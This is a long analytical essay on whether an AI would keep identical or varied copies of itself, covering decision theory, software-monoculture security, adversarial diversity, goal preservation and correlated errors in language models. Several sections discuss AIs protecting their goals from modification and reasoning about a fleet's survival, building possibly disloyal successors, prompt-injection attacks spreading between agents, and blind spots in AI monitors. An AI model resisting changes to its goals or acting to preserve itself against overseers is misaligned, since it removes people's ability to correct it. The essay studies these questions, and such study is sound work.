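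Manski argues that splitting is even more attractive if x-pox arrives in two waves, because half of the early patients survive and the agency learns how to save all the later ones. But the agency could also learn this by giving everyone in the first wave the same treatment. If they die, it knows that the other treatment works. A risk-neutral Bayesian agency would give the whole first wave the treatment that was more likely to work. Similarly, a chess AI that expected B to win 60% of its games could give B to every copy and return to A if the results were bad.

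An AI whose copies are all the same can learn from a mistake only if some of them survive it. If B might destroy every copy that used it, the AI would need to keep some copies using A so that they could act on the result.

A risk-neutral Bayesian also has a reason to experiment when an option looks worse but might be better. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 30% chance that B wins 90% of its games and a 70% chance that it wins 30%. B's expected win rate is then 48%, slightly below A's 50%. The AI has 100 copies, and each plays 1,000 games a month for ten months. If it never tries B, it can expect 500,000 wins.

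If one copy uses B for the first month, the AI loses 20 wins on average, and 1,000 games are easily enough to tell a 90% win rate from a 30% one. If B proves to be the better design, which has a 30% chance, the AI would give it to every copy and gain 40,000 wins a month for the remaining nine months. The average gain is 0.3 × 9 × 40,000 = 108,000 wins. If half the fleet tried B, the AI would lose 1,000 wins on average instead of 20 and get hardly any more useful information.

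Variety saves time when there are many new designs to test. Ten copies could each try a different design and finish in one month, whereas copies that always changed together would need ten months to try all ten. This reason for variety disappears once the AI knows which design is best.

### When a trial is enough

The one-copy trial makes the fleet varied for a month, and then all the copies are alike again. An AI that could test designs in a simulation might not need even that much variety. Either way, the AI does not have to commit to a lasting mix, because it can change its copies' software when the results arrive, much as some organisms respond to cues.

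Manski's own work shows how much difference a little data can make. Manski considers a new treatment that either works or fails for each patient, a familiar treatment with a known success rate, and a trial of the new one. If only the average success rate matters, any rule that splits the population at more than one trial result is inferior, meaning that some other rule does at least as well whatever the truth is, and better in some cases. So a planner who uses minimax regret to decide how to respond to the trial would give everyone the same treatment after any trial result, except perhaps a single borderline one. Manski suggests that either small experiments fundamentally change the right choice, or extending minimax regret to sample data is less natural than it looks.

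A trial has this effect only if it measures what the planner needs to know. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) studies a government that must judge a policy from its results in other countries. Even precise results from abroad leave a range of possible effects at home. If the range is narrow, an all-or-nothing rule can minimise the largest regret. If it is wide enough, infinitely many rules do so, and all of them split the population for at least some results. A planner using minimax regret would then have reason to split the population, but the criterion would not determine the proportions. Planners who consider only the worst case would ignore the data and keep the old policy.

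An AI that tests its designs only in simulation, without knowing how closely the simulation matches the real world, is in the same position as this government. More simulated games would not remove that doubt, so a minimax-regret AI might keep a mixed fleet indefinitely. A risk-neutral Bayesian would still use whichever design had the higher expected win rate, or look for a small real-world test.

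A test sometimes can't be kept small because its effects spread. In Manski's example of climate policy, governments could apply different emissions rules to different firms, but they could not confine the consequences to those firms, because emissions anywhere affect the whole planet. Similarly, websites might respond to one badly behaved copy of the chess AI by banning every copy, so even a small trial could put the whole fleet at risk.

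### Blind spots

All of these methods start from a list of what might be true. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, argues that planners should judge a decision rule by its performance in every state of the world they think possible, not just those their models describe. This would protect an AI from relying too much on a convenient model, but not from a possibility it had never considered.

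Suppose B actually wins only 10% of its games, because opponents have a reply that the AI overlooked. The minimax-regret fleet, with two-thirds of its copies on B, then wins about 23% of its games, whereas a fleet that used only A would have won 50%. The shortfall is 27 points, twice the maximum of 13 that the AI had calculated. The Bayesian that gave B to every copy falls short by 40 points, so the split does limit the damage, but only because A does not share B's weakness.

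If the AI wrote both designs, they may well share weaknesses, because it would have used the same knowledge for both and probably the same idea of which situations were worth testing. Knight and Leveson's programmers made some of the same mistakes even though they worked separately, and a single designer would presumably repeat its mistakes more often. A false premise behind every design could therefore lead to a common-cause failure, however many variants the fleet contained.

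A Bayesian AI can assign some probability to possibilities it has not thought of, but it would still not know which variants would cope with them. It could change its designs at random, or use designs from people or other AIs, who might make different mistakes. But most random changes to a working program make it worse, and the AI would have to rely on its own judgement to decide which outside designs to trust.

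## Does an adversary change the answer?

In the examples so far, a design's chance of failing did not depend on how many copies used it. An adversary changes that, because someone who wants to stop the chess AI will look hardest for flaws in the design that most of its copies share. Even a risk-neutral AI that values every copy equally can then have a reason to split its copies between different designs.

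### Matching pennies

Game theorists often introduce the problem with a game called matching pennies. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then reveal them together. Even keeps both pennies if they match, and Odd keeps both if they differ. A player who always shows heads will lose every round once the other notices.

The solution is a mixed strategy, which means choosing between actions at random with fixed probabilities. If Odd shows heads half the time, Even's average winnings are zero whatever Even does, and the same is true for Odd if Even shows heads half the time. When both play this way, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

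The probabilities depend on what the opponent wants. Suppose a sponsor raises Even's prize to seven pennies when both coins show heads, while Odd still loses only one. Odd must now show heads just one time in five, or Even could profit by always choosing heads. Similarly, a defender should rely less on a design that an attacker especially wants to break, even if losing it hurts the defender no more than losing another.

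### One random design, or two designs at once

Suppose the chess AI has 90 copies, each of which can use design A or design B. A copy using A wins one game a day on average, and a copy using B wins 0.8. A hacker who wants to reduce the AI's wins can prepare one attack, which disables every copy of one design. If all the copies always use A, the hacker attacks A and the AI wins no games.

The AI could make itself unpredictable by picking one design at random for the whole fleet, choosing A with probability 4/9 and B with probability 5/9. If the hacker has prepared for A, the AI has a 5/9 chance of having 90 working copies of B, which win 72 games a day, so it averages 40 wins a day. If the hacker has prepared for B, the AI has a 4/9 chance of winning 90 games a day, which also averages 40.

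The AI could instead build a mixed fleet of 40 copies of A and 50 of B. Each group wins 40 games a day, so 40 wins remain whichever group the hacker disables. If the hacker must choose a target before seeing the fleet, a risk-neutral AI has no reason to prefer the mixed fleet to the random draw. But a hacker who can see the fleet before attacking will disable all of a randomly drawn fleet every time, and can eliminate only half of a mixed fleet's wins.

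The AI may also be unsure whether an attack will come. This table shows its average daily wins against a hacker who sees the fleet and disables the more valuable group.

| Chance of an attack | All 90 copies use A | 40 use A and 50 use B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 80 |
| 10% | 81 | 76 |
| 20% | 72 | 72 |
| 50% | 45 | 60 |
| 100% | 0 | 40 |

Starting from a split of 40 A copies and 50 B copies, switching a copy from B to A adds 0.2 wins if there is no attack and loses 0.8 if there is one. If the chance of an attack is below 20%, the AI should therefore use A for every copy. Above 20%, it should keep the original split, with about 44% of copies using A. It should never use A for fewer than 40 copies, because B would then be the more valuable target as well as the weaker design.

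The split may also affect whether the hacker attacks. If preparing an attack is worthwhile only when it stops at least 50 wins a day, the hacker will attack the all-A fleet but not the divided one. By dividing its fleet, the AI then wins 80 games a day instead of none. *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) similarly argues that if attackers had to tailor every intrusion to one computer, only the most valuable computers would be worth attacking.

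These results assume that each win is worth the same to the AI. If the AI had to win 60 games a day to stay in a tournament, a divided fleet would always fall short after an attack, while a fleet of one randomly chosen design would have an even chance against a hacker who had to commit first. If the AI needed only 40 wins, the divided fleet would always succeed.

### How many designs must the attacker break?

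So far, the hacker's gain has been proportional to the number of copies disabled, but some attackers need to break into only one copy. Suppose every copy stores the same secret opening preparation, and a rival wants to steal it. Each design independently has a 10% chance of containing a flaw the rival can use. With five designs, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the rival instead wants to stop the AI from playing altogether, it has to break all five designs, and the chance that it can is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

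| Number of designs | One breach is enough | A majority is needed | All are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |

If the designs shared flaws, as Knight and Leveson's programs did, the figures in the last two columns would be higher and those in the first would be lower, though never below 10%.

An AI can sometimes arrange its variants so that an attacker has to break all of them. *N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues, describes a system that runs several versions of a program on the same input and watches for differences in their behaviour. An attacker must then compromise every version with one input, but the versions are built so that, for large classes of attack, an input that works against one will not work against the others. This protection doesn't depend on keeping anything secret.

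Other attackers must control the system for a certain share of the time to win. *Quantitative Analysis of Active Cyber Defenses Based on Temporal Platform Diversity* (Carter, Okhravi and Riordan, 2014) considers a defender with five operating systems. The attacker can break three of them, but the defender does not know which. The attacker wins by controlling the system more than half the time. If the defender rotates through all five, the attacker has control 60% of the time and is sure to win. If the defender picks two at random and alternates between them, the attacker wins only if both are vulnerable, and the chance of that is 30%.

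The same counting gives the attacker a 60% chance against one randomly chosen system, 70% against three and 40% against four. Rotating between two or four systems is safer than rotating between three, partly because an attacker who has control exactly half the time doesn't win. So more variety is not always safer, even against the same attacker. Carter and colleagues conclude that rotating between systems helps against attacks that must keep control for some time, but can hurt against fast attacks that need to succeed only once.

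### The argument over software monoculture

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether a monoculture, in which most computers run the same software, is dangerous. Forrest and colleagues pointed out that an attack developed on one machine is likely to work on thousands of others. They proposed randomising details that do not affect what a program does, so that each machine differs slightly from the rest.

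The researchers tested this on an attack that overfilled a block of memory in a Linux printing program. To succeed, the attacker had to know exactly how far that block was from another item in memory. The researchers changed the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program, so that it added between 8 and 64 bytes of padding, in steps of eight. This stopped the attack and made almost no difference to the speed of two other programs. But they tested only one attack, and they expected such changes to help mainly against attacks of this type.

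This padding also shows the difference between unpredictability and diversity. Suppose there are 800 machines and an attack works against only one of the eight possible amounts. If all the machines share one randomly chosen amount, the attack has a 1 in 8 chance of hitting all 800. If each machine's amount is chosen separately at random, the attack hits about 100. The average number hit is 100 either way, but an attacker who can examine one machine first and match the attack to it will hit all 800 if they share an amount, and still only about 100 if the amounts were chosen separately.

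Defenders can also keep changing the details, but Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight argue that this often adds little protection against sophisticated attackers. For example, an attacker who can try the eight possible amounts of padding one after another needs 4.5 tries on average if the amount stays the same. If it changes at random after every try, the attacker needs eight on average, which is less than twice as many.

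In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues extended the argument from programs to whole markets. By their figures, Microsoft Windows made up 94% of the operating systems sold to American consumers in 2002. They argued that spare computers protect against random faults but not against an attack that spreads through a flaw all the machines share. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

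Freedom to Tinker (2004) gives two reasons why common software suffers more from attacks: it is a more attractive target, and an infection is more likely to find another vulnerable machine. The second effect can be very strong. Suppose each infected copy in a large fleet tries to infect three others at random, and succeeds only with those that share its design. With one design, each infection leads to three more. With two equally common designs, it leads to 1.5, so the attack still spreads through much of the half that has the vulnerable design. With four, it leads to 0.75, and an outbreak reaches four copies on average before dying out. An attacker who could break all four designs would cancel this benefit. Geer and colleagues note that the Nimda worm could already spread through any of five separate flaws.

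Dave Aucsmith made the case against diversity in *Monoculture*, a debate with Geer (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003). Companies standardise because it makes systems cheaper to buy, run and maintain. Aucsmith observed that an airline does not fly as many types of aircraft as it can in case a design defect grounds one of them. The comparison works for cost but not for attacks, because hackers deliberately target the most common software, while design defects arise by accident.

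Obelheiro, Bessani and colleagues report in *How Practical are Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems?* (2006) that each additional version of a program costs about 70–80% as much as the first. At 75%, five versions would cost four times as much as one. The saving comes from reusing requirements and tests, though Prokop advised starting with different requirements. An AI that writes its own software might spend much less, but it would still have to maintain every version.

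Schneier, who helped write the 2003 report, later accepted several objections to it. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) noted that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings and defences. Schneier also argued that experts can secure one system better than less skilled staff can secure two, and that two kinds of system are "little better than one". Finally, a network is roughly as secure as its weakest part, so a varied network can be easier to break into. This last objection applies when one breach is enough, so it does not undermine the argument about attacks that have to spread.

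Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, favoured a compromise in which computers all run the same software but vary its details automatically. Microsoft had announced in 2006 that it would build this kind of randomisation into Windows Vista. An AI could do the same with one well-tested design and avoid most of the work of creating separate ones, but copies that differ only in how they arrange their memory would presumably still make the same mistakes of judgement.

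This debate is difficult partly because millions of separate owners choose the software. Neti, Somayaji and Locasto (2012), in *Software diversity*, model two owners who both run a program with a known flaw. Each can stay or switch at a cost of 4, and each incurs a penalty of 10 if they end up with the same program. In the symmetric equilibrium, each stays with probability 0.7, so they make the same choice 58% of the time, although both want to differ. A single AI in charge of the whole fleet could avoid this by assigning a program to each machine. Neti and colleagues also cautioned that nobody had yet shown that diversity improves software security in general.

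### How many flaws do different products share?

In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) measured how much the security flaws of 11 operating systems overlap. They took 2,270 flaws recorded in a public database between 1994 and 2011 and checked which of the systems each one affected.

| Pair of systems | Flaws in each | Flaws in both |
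|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 and 444 | 66 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 and 279 | 57 |
| Solaris and Windows 2000 | 426 and 495 | 10 |
| Red Hat and Windows 2000 | 444 and 495 | 2 |

Windows 2008 shared 84% of its recorded flaws with its predecessor, so running both would have given little protection. Systems from different families shared very few. This supports Geer's side of the debate more strongly than Knight and Leveson's experiment might suggest, although the records cover only reported flaws.

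Some sharing is hard to avoid. Only seven of the flaws that an attacker could use over a network against a server with no extra applications affected four or more systems. Three of those were in code for TCP, a set of rules that computers use to exchange data. Variants of an AI that work together also need a common way to communicate, which could give an attacker a route into all of them.

Garcia and colleagues add that variety gives defenders more time. Some groups of four servers keep working correctly if an attacker takes over one server, but not two. If the servers are identical, one flaw the defenders haven't found is enough to take over all four. If they share no flaws, the attacker needs two flaws to disrupt the group, and the defenders may have fixed the first before the attacker finds the second.

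### Attacks that spread between AI agents

AI agents read each other's messages and files, so a message that misleads one agent may mislead others. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the common-cause failures that can follow when all agents run on the same model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) surveys earlier demonstrations, including one in which a single image placed in a shared store could compromise a whole group of agents.

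*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested how far such an attack could spread in simulated groups of 30 people and their AI assistants. The attack started with three assistants in each group and, in all 12 runs, spread until it had infected every assistant or could reach no more. The runs did not compare uniform groups with mixed ones, so they don't measure how much variety would help.

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) offers better evidence on that point. The researchers tried one attack on teams of web-browsing agents, running 36 trials on each of four models. It succeeded in most trials for two models, half for another and none for the fourth. Strengthening the agents' instructions helped some models but not others. This attack would therefore probably not compromise a whole fleet built on several models. But if one compromised agent were enough for the attacker, the weakest model would determine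 how safe the fleet was. The researchers also thought a subtler attack would probably have fooled agents that resisted this one.

Defences can also reduce variety. A defence that makes agents behave more alike could stop one attack and leave them all open to the next. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) presents a defence that examines each agent's own chat history and stored images, and one of its stated aims is to avoid making the agents behave more alike.

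The same problem affects programs that watch for attacks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) shows, in a mathematical model of financial systems, that adding copies of one AI monitor does nothing about a blind spot they all share. Only monitors that observe different things can help. In the same model, better detection reduces the harm that monitors can see but increases the harm they can't, because attackers move to the blind spots.

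## Would it vary its goals as well as its methods?

Bugs, false beliefs and hackers can all give an AI a reason to vary how its copies work, but much less reason to vary their goals. Suppose the chess AI builds a variant that runs on new software and whose goals include checkers as well as chess. The variant may survive a bug that destroys every other copy, but it would survive just as well if its only goal were chess. A different goal is worth adding only if it brings some benefit that different software, beliefs or methods can't.

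### The case for keeping one goal

An agent deciding whether to change its goal judges the change by the goal it already has. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give the example of an AI that makes paperclips and considers pursuing thumbtacks instead. It will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is usually the one it has. The same test applies to the goal it gives a successor.

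Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, stressed that a system that subtly alters its goal while rewriting itself may act badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its future. An agent that loves books could end up burning them because of an error or a malicious suggestion. Omohundro expected such systems to study themselves closely and write out their goals explicitly before changing anything. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he predicted that almost all self-improving systems would protect their goals from modification.

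Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals. An intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns, so a chess AI can assign one copy to study openings and another to find opponents.

There are exceptions. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its goal that it never expects to use. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to press a certain button as often as possible, even though each press will change what it wants. Pressing the button still best serves its present goal.

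### Desires drawn at random

Gallow also asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we knew nothing about its desires. He treats the desires as randomly drawn, with no outcome more likely than any other to please the agent. In a single choice between two options, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. If the choice were simply between identical copies and varied ones, this method would give us no reason to expect one over the other.

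It does predict something about changing desires. Suppose the agent can either keep its desires and later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. If the agent cares only about the prize, changing its desires can't help, because it is equally likely to want *a*, which it would get anyway, or *b*, which it would lose.

The agent may also care whether its desires change. It then compares three outcomes: *a* with the old desires, *b* with the old desires, and *a* with the new ones. Keeping its desires gives it the better of the first two so, as Gallow shows, it is more likely than not to keep them. If the strength of its liking for each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, each has a one in three chance of being its favourite, so it keeps its desires two times in three. With ten prizes instead of two, it keeps them ten times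 in eleven.

This gives Omohundro and Bostrom limited support. Gallow points out that the result depends on the decision the agent faces, and he offers no way to say which decisions are typical. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. When there are three or more options, he does find a mild bias towards those that leave less to chance. By that reasoning, an agent with random desires would be slightly less likely to build variants whose behaviour it couldn't predict.

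Real AI systems don't get their desires at random, and Gallow grants that a system trained for a task may well want to do that task. If we know that an AI wants only to play chess, we can be more confident than his probabilities suggest that it would reject a successor that wants to play checkers.

### Doubt about what the goal means

An AI might be unsure what its own goal requires. Suppose the chess AI's goal is to beat good players, and it is 70% confident that "players" means people and 30% confident that it means chess programs. It has ten copies, and each can win 100 games a day against either kind of opponent.

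The AI could give seven copies the goal of beating people and three the goal of beating programs. On average, 0.7 × 700 + 0.3 × 300 = 580 of their daily wins would count. If it instead gave all ten its own uncertain goal, they would all play people, and 700 daily wins would count on average. Once the AI learned which reading was right, the ten copies with the uncertain goal would all play the right opponents, and 1,000 wins a day would count. The copies with fixed goals would have no reason to switch, so their average would stay at 580.

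Miller and colleagues make the same point about an AI that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. The AI doesn't need a new utility function when somebody settles the conjecture, because the old one already covers both cases. Bostrom thinks people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what their values are and want their beliefs about them to improve. They too would be learning about their goals rather than replacing them.

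A risk-averse AI that could never settle the question might still send some copies to play programs. This would vary their assignments, but all ten copies would still want whatever the goal really meant.

### A representative with other wishes

Bargaining gives a better reason for varying goals. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator can gain by being visibly unable to give way. One way to arrange this is to send a representative who wants something different.

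Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, modeled two firms that sell the same product. Each owner cares only about profit but can pay a manager partly for sales, and each manager knows how the other is paid. A manager paid partly for sales will produce more, and the rival manager, expecting a lower price, will cut back.

Suppose the price is 100 minus the total number of units sold, and each unit costs 40 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 20 units and earns 400. If the first owner instead has the manager maximise a weighted sum of profit (0.625) and sales revenue (0.375), the manager behaves as if a unit cost 25 and makes 30 units. The rival cuts back to 15. The first firm then earns 450 and the second 225, so the first owner makes more profit by hiring a manager who doesn't aim solely to maximise profit.

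But the second owner can do the same. When each owner chooses the best weights in response to the other's, each firm makes 24 units and earns only 288. The best goal to give a manager also depends on the market. If the firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, each owner wants a manager who is reluctant to sell, because a high price encourages the rival to raise its own.

Miller and colleagues give a simpler case in which two agents must agree how to divide $100 or get nothing. A tough agent, one that would hate to accept less than $80, will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two tough agents get nothing. Suppose many AIs choose their representatives before seeing anyone else's, and two ordinary representatives split the money equally. If a share q of the representatives are tough, a tough one averages 80(1 − q) dollars and an ordinary one averages 20q + 50(1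 − q). These averages are equal when q is 0.6, and each AI then gets $32 on average, compared with $50 if they had all sent ordinary representatives.

An AI might therefore send out negotiators that don't share its goal. But a firm's owner can rewrite a manager's contract next year, and the manager never had to stop caring about other things. If the AI can overrule its negotiator as easily, its opponents have little reason to give way, but if it can't, it has created an agent that it doesn't control. It could limit the danger by giving the negotiator authority over only one deal.

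The AI might also keep the negotiator's design but give it distorted information. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful* (2026) builds on work by Kolumbus and Nisan, who found that people who delegate to a learning program can gain by misreporting their preferences to it.

### Competitors that reward a change of goal

Miller and colleagues think the AI might change its own goal as well as a representative's. It would do this only if it expected a better result by its old goal, cared how others treated it, and had a utility function that others could at least partly see. In their example, an AI promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Alice foresees that once she has done so, the AI will gain nothing by giving her the reward, so she treats it badly. If the AI visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking promises, Alice can trust it, and it does better even by its old goal.

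Such a commitment can also backfire. Suppose an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If attackers know that the AI can't lie, it will say so when the castle is strong, and they can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. It then loses the castle half the time. If attackers know that the AI may lie, they can't tell whether the castle is strong or weak, so they only raid the surrounding fields, and the AI may lose less on average.

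How far an AI's goal would shift depends on how much competition it faces. An AI much stronger than everyone around it doesn't need to please anyone, so Miller and colleagues expect it to keep its goal. At the other extreme, they imagine many AIs that share the same technology, can't agree to limit their competition, and die if they fall slightly behind. If caring more about being a good ally brings an AI more resources, each AI has to care about it slightly more than its competitors do, until almost nothing remains of its original goal.

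This is a verbal argument from a simple example, and it assumes severe conditions. Even if it is right, it doesn't imply that the copies would have varied goals. Competition would push the survivors to adopt nearly the same utility function, so their goals would change but become more alike.

The same paper shows how an AI could lose its goal through steps that each looked sensible. A paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and each agrees to value both products equally. A stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its view. By their current standard, enough extra thumbtacks make up for having no paperclips, so they agree, and the AI built to make paperclips now works against making them.

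It could have prevented this by accepting the alliance only with a rule against any later change that it would have rejected under its original goal. But a partner might not trust an AI that was still so closely tied to its old goal. Partners would also worry about hidden code that restored the old goal after a while. The changed AI would worry about this too, since it would no longer want to go back, and it would have to spend resources searching for such code.

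### How a new method becomes a new goal

An AI could accidentally create a successor with different goals. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, imagines an AI that people trained to make paperclips and that came to value bending metal because bending earned it high scores. It then trains a more capable successor with the same scoring rule. The successor finds that casting paperclips is faster, earns high scores for it, and comes to value casting. The successor is better by the scoring rule, but it competes with the original for metal that the original wants to bend.

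Researchers have seen simple versions of this. Salib describes an AI that learned to open locked chests in a virtual world where keys were always scarcer than chests. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had apparently learned to value keys for themselves. The language model that Arghal and colleagues studied similarly kept picking up a key that opened nothing.

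A variant of a chess-playing AI that was trained to attack early might come to value attacking for its own sake. The original wouldn't notice as long as attacks won games. It would find out only when the variant kept attacking even against opponents who defended well.

The risk that a variant will have different goals depends on how the AI makes it. Moving a copy to another country or running it on another company's chips at the same speed leaves everything it has learned unchanged. New instructions change what a language model does but not its weights. Retraining changes the weights, and a new model trained from scratch inherits nothing from the original. Roughly speaking, the more a method changes, the better it protects against a shared flaw, so the variants that protect the AI best are also the most likely to have different goals.

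### Can an AI trust what it builds?

Salib concludes that an AI faces much the same alignment problem with its successors as people face with AI. Gans (2017) had reached a similar result in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. In that paper's economic model, a paperclip-making AI may hold back from developing greater powers because they could deprive it of resources for paperclips. Salib objects that Gans assumed an AI could improve itself only by building narrower models that specialise in gaining power, and could never solve the alignment problem.

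Salib argues that exact copies of an AI may still conflict, even though they have the same goals, if those goals refer to the agent itself. If the chess AI aims to win games itself, its copy will aim to win games itself too, and the two will compete for opponents. Salib expects such goals to be common because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. That seems plausible but not inevitable, since training can also reward a group of copies for their joint result.

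An AI that could read its own goals from its weights could also check whether a variant shared them. Salib grants that an AI able to align its successors could improve itself safely, but predicts that AIs will be able to recognise the danger before they can remove it. Until then, an AI could run a variant briefly, in confinement, and delete it when the job was done.

Salib's argument is also about successors more capable than their makers. A variant made as a hedge can be equally capable or slightly worse, because it only has to fail at different times from the original. If one of ten such copies were disloyal, the other nine would have a much better chance of stopping it than of stopping a more capable successor.

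Some researchers have tried to state exactly what an agent would need in order to trust its successor. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action serves its goal, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions in advance, because a useful successor will think of actions that the original AI hasn't. It needs a general guarantee that whenever the successor proves from T that an action serves the goal, the action does serve it.

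Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, limits what the AI could guarantee about a successor's reasoning. For any consistent set of axioms T strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and any statement φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. If a successor used the same axioms, the AI could therefore guarantee only those conclusions that it could already prove. It could guarantee the reasoning of a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would have to be weaker than the one before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. Later work has looked at agents that use probabilities instead of proofs, and so need only expect their successors to reason reliably.

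The theorem applies to an exact copy as much as to a variant, but it matters less for the copy. An AI that already acts on whatever T proves takes no new logical risk by running a second program that does the same, but it does take a new risk if the variant reasons from different axioms. An AI that maximises expected utility doesn't need a proof in either case, but it does need to know how likely the successor is to betray it and how much harm that would do.

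### What the risk is worth

Mixing designs A and B cut the yearly chance of losing every copy from 5% to 0.5%. Suppose that B also brings a chance d that its copies turn out to want something else and ruin the whole project. The mixed fleet then gets through the year with probability 0.995 × (1 − d), compared with 0.95 for ten copies of A. The two are equal when

d = 1 − 0.95/0.995 ≈ 0.045.

A chance of ruinous defection above about 4.5% therefore outweighs the gain. The limit is lower if a hostile successor would be worse than no successor. If a B that fought against chess would be twice as bad for the AI as losing every copy, the break-even chance falls to about 2.3%.

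A single copy of B gave most of the protection, and the break-even chance of ruin for a fleet with one copy is about 3.7%. Going from one copy to five makes sense only if it raises the chance of ruin by less than about 0.9 percentage points. It could easily raise it by more, since five disloyal copies could defeat the other five more easily than one could defeat the rest of the fleet.

More designs make the problem worse, as they do when an attacker needs to break only one of them. Suppose the AI replaced the five copies of B with five new, different designs, each with an independent chance of a ruinous goal. Even if this removed every other risk of total loss, each design's chance of ruin would have to stay below about 1% for the change to help.

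Milder drift matters less. If B's copies spent less than about 9% of their time on checkers, a fleet that was half B would still be expected to do more chess the following year than an all-A fleet.

So far, d has been a yearly risk, like the flaw in A. But B's goal may be fixed, right or wrong, when the AI builds B. In that case, the AI takes the risk once and benefits from the mixed fleet every year afterwards.

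| Years the AI cares about | Chance that an all-A fleet lasts | Chance that a mixed fleet lasts if B is loyal | Break-even chance that B is disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 95% | 37% |
| 50 | 8% | 78% | 90% |

An AI that cared only about still having a fleet in 50 years might accept a successor that would probably betray it, because its present design would almost certainly fail by then. The AI would be wiser to spend a few of those years examining the successor first.

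### Building, checking and coordinating

Checking takes computing time, but it can make a bad hedge worthwhile. Suppose B has a 6% chance of ruin in the coming year, and a thorough inspection would lower this to 1% but use 2% of the fleet's computing time. Without the inspection, the mixed fleet's expected output is 0.995 × 0.94 = 93.5% of a full year's work, less than the 95% from ten copies of A. With the inspection, it is 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 96.5%.

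Varied copies take more work to check than identical ones. If the AI makes exact copies of itself, it can learn about all of them by testing one, and it can often predict what a copy will do by working out what it would do itself. Each new design needs its own development, tests and repairs.

Coordination also becomes harder with more designs, because each pair has to work together, and going from two designs to five raises the number of pairs from one to ten. A shared way to communicate would simplify this, but a disloyal variant could exploit it as easily as a hacker could.

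Economists have studied the same difficulty in firms. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) reviews their theories, in which delegating saves the attention of the person in charge but becomes risky when the delegate wants something else and is hard to monitor. It cites work by Dessein, according to which delegating a decision is efficient only if the delegate's preferences are close enough to one's own. Aghion and Tirole argue that real authority belongs to whoever has the information and takes the initiative, even if the formal rules give it to someone else. An AI that let its variants specialise could remain formally in charge but know too little about their work to overrule them.

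## How different are copies of today's AI systems?

The mixed fleet of A and B was safer than ten copies of A because the two designs' fatal flaws were independent of each other. An AI that wanted variants today could build them from hundreds of existing language models. Researchers have measured how often these models make the same mistakes and how similar their answers are to questions with no right answer. The measurements of mistakes better indicate whether a second model would protect against a flaw in the first.

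### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
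|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

If an AI asks two of the Helm models each question and treats any disagreement as a warning, it gets no warning in an average of 60% of the cases where both are wrong. Two copies of one model that always answered alike would never give a warning, so a different second model helps, but less than an independent one would. The figures don't measure how often two models fail on the same question, which matters more when one correct answer is enough.

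On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a maker raised agreement between two models by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they had different makers and architectures. An AI that just combined the two most accurate models would therefore tend to get a pair with similar weaknesses. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors either. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

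Some of these shared errors may be correct answers that were marked wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had answered incorrectly. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six more. The paper attributes this to flaws in the test. If an answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and lose marks for it, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement. Faulty answer keys are unlikely to explain all the agreement, since nearly every pair of models, including weak ones, agreed more often than chance would predict.

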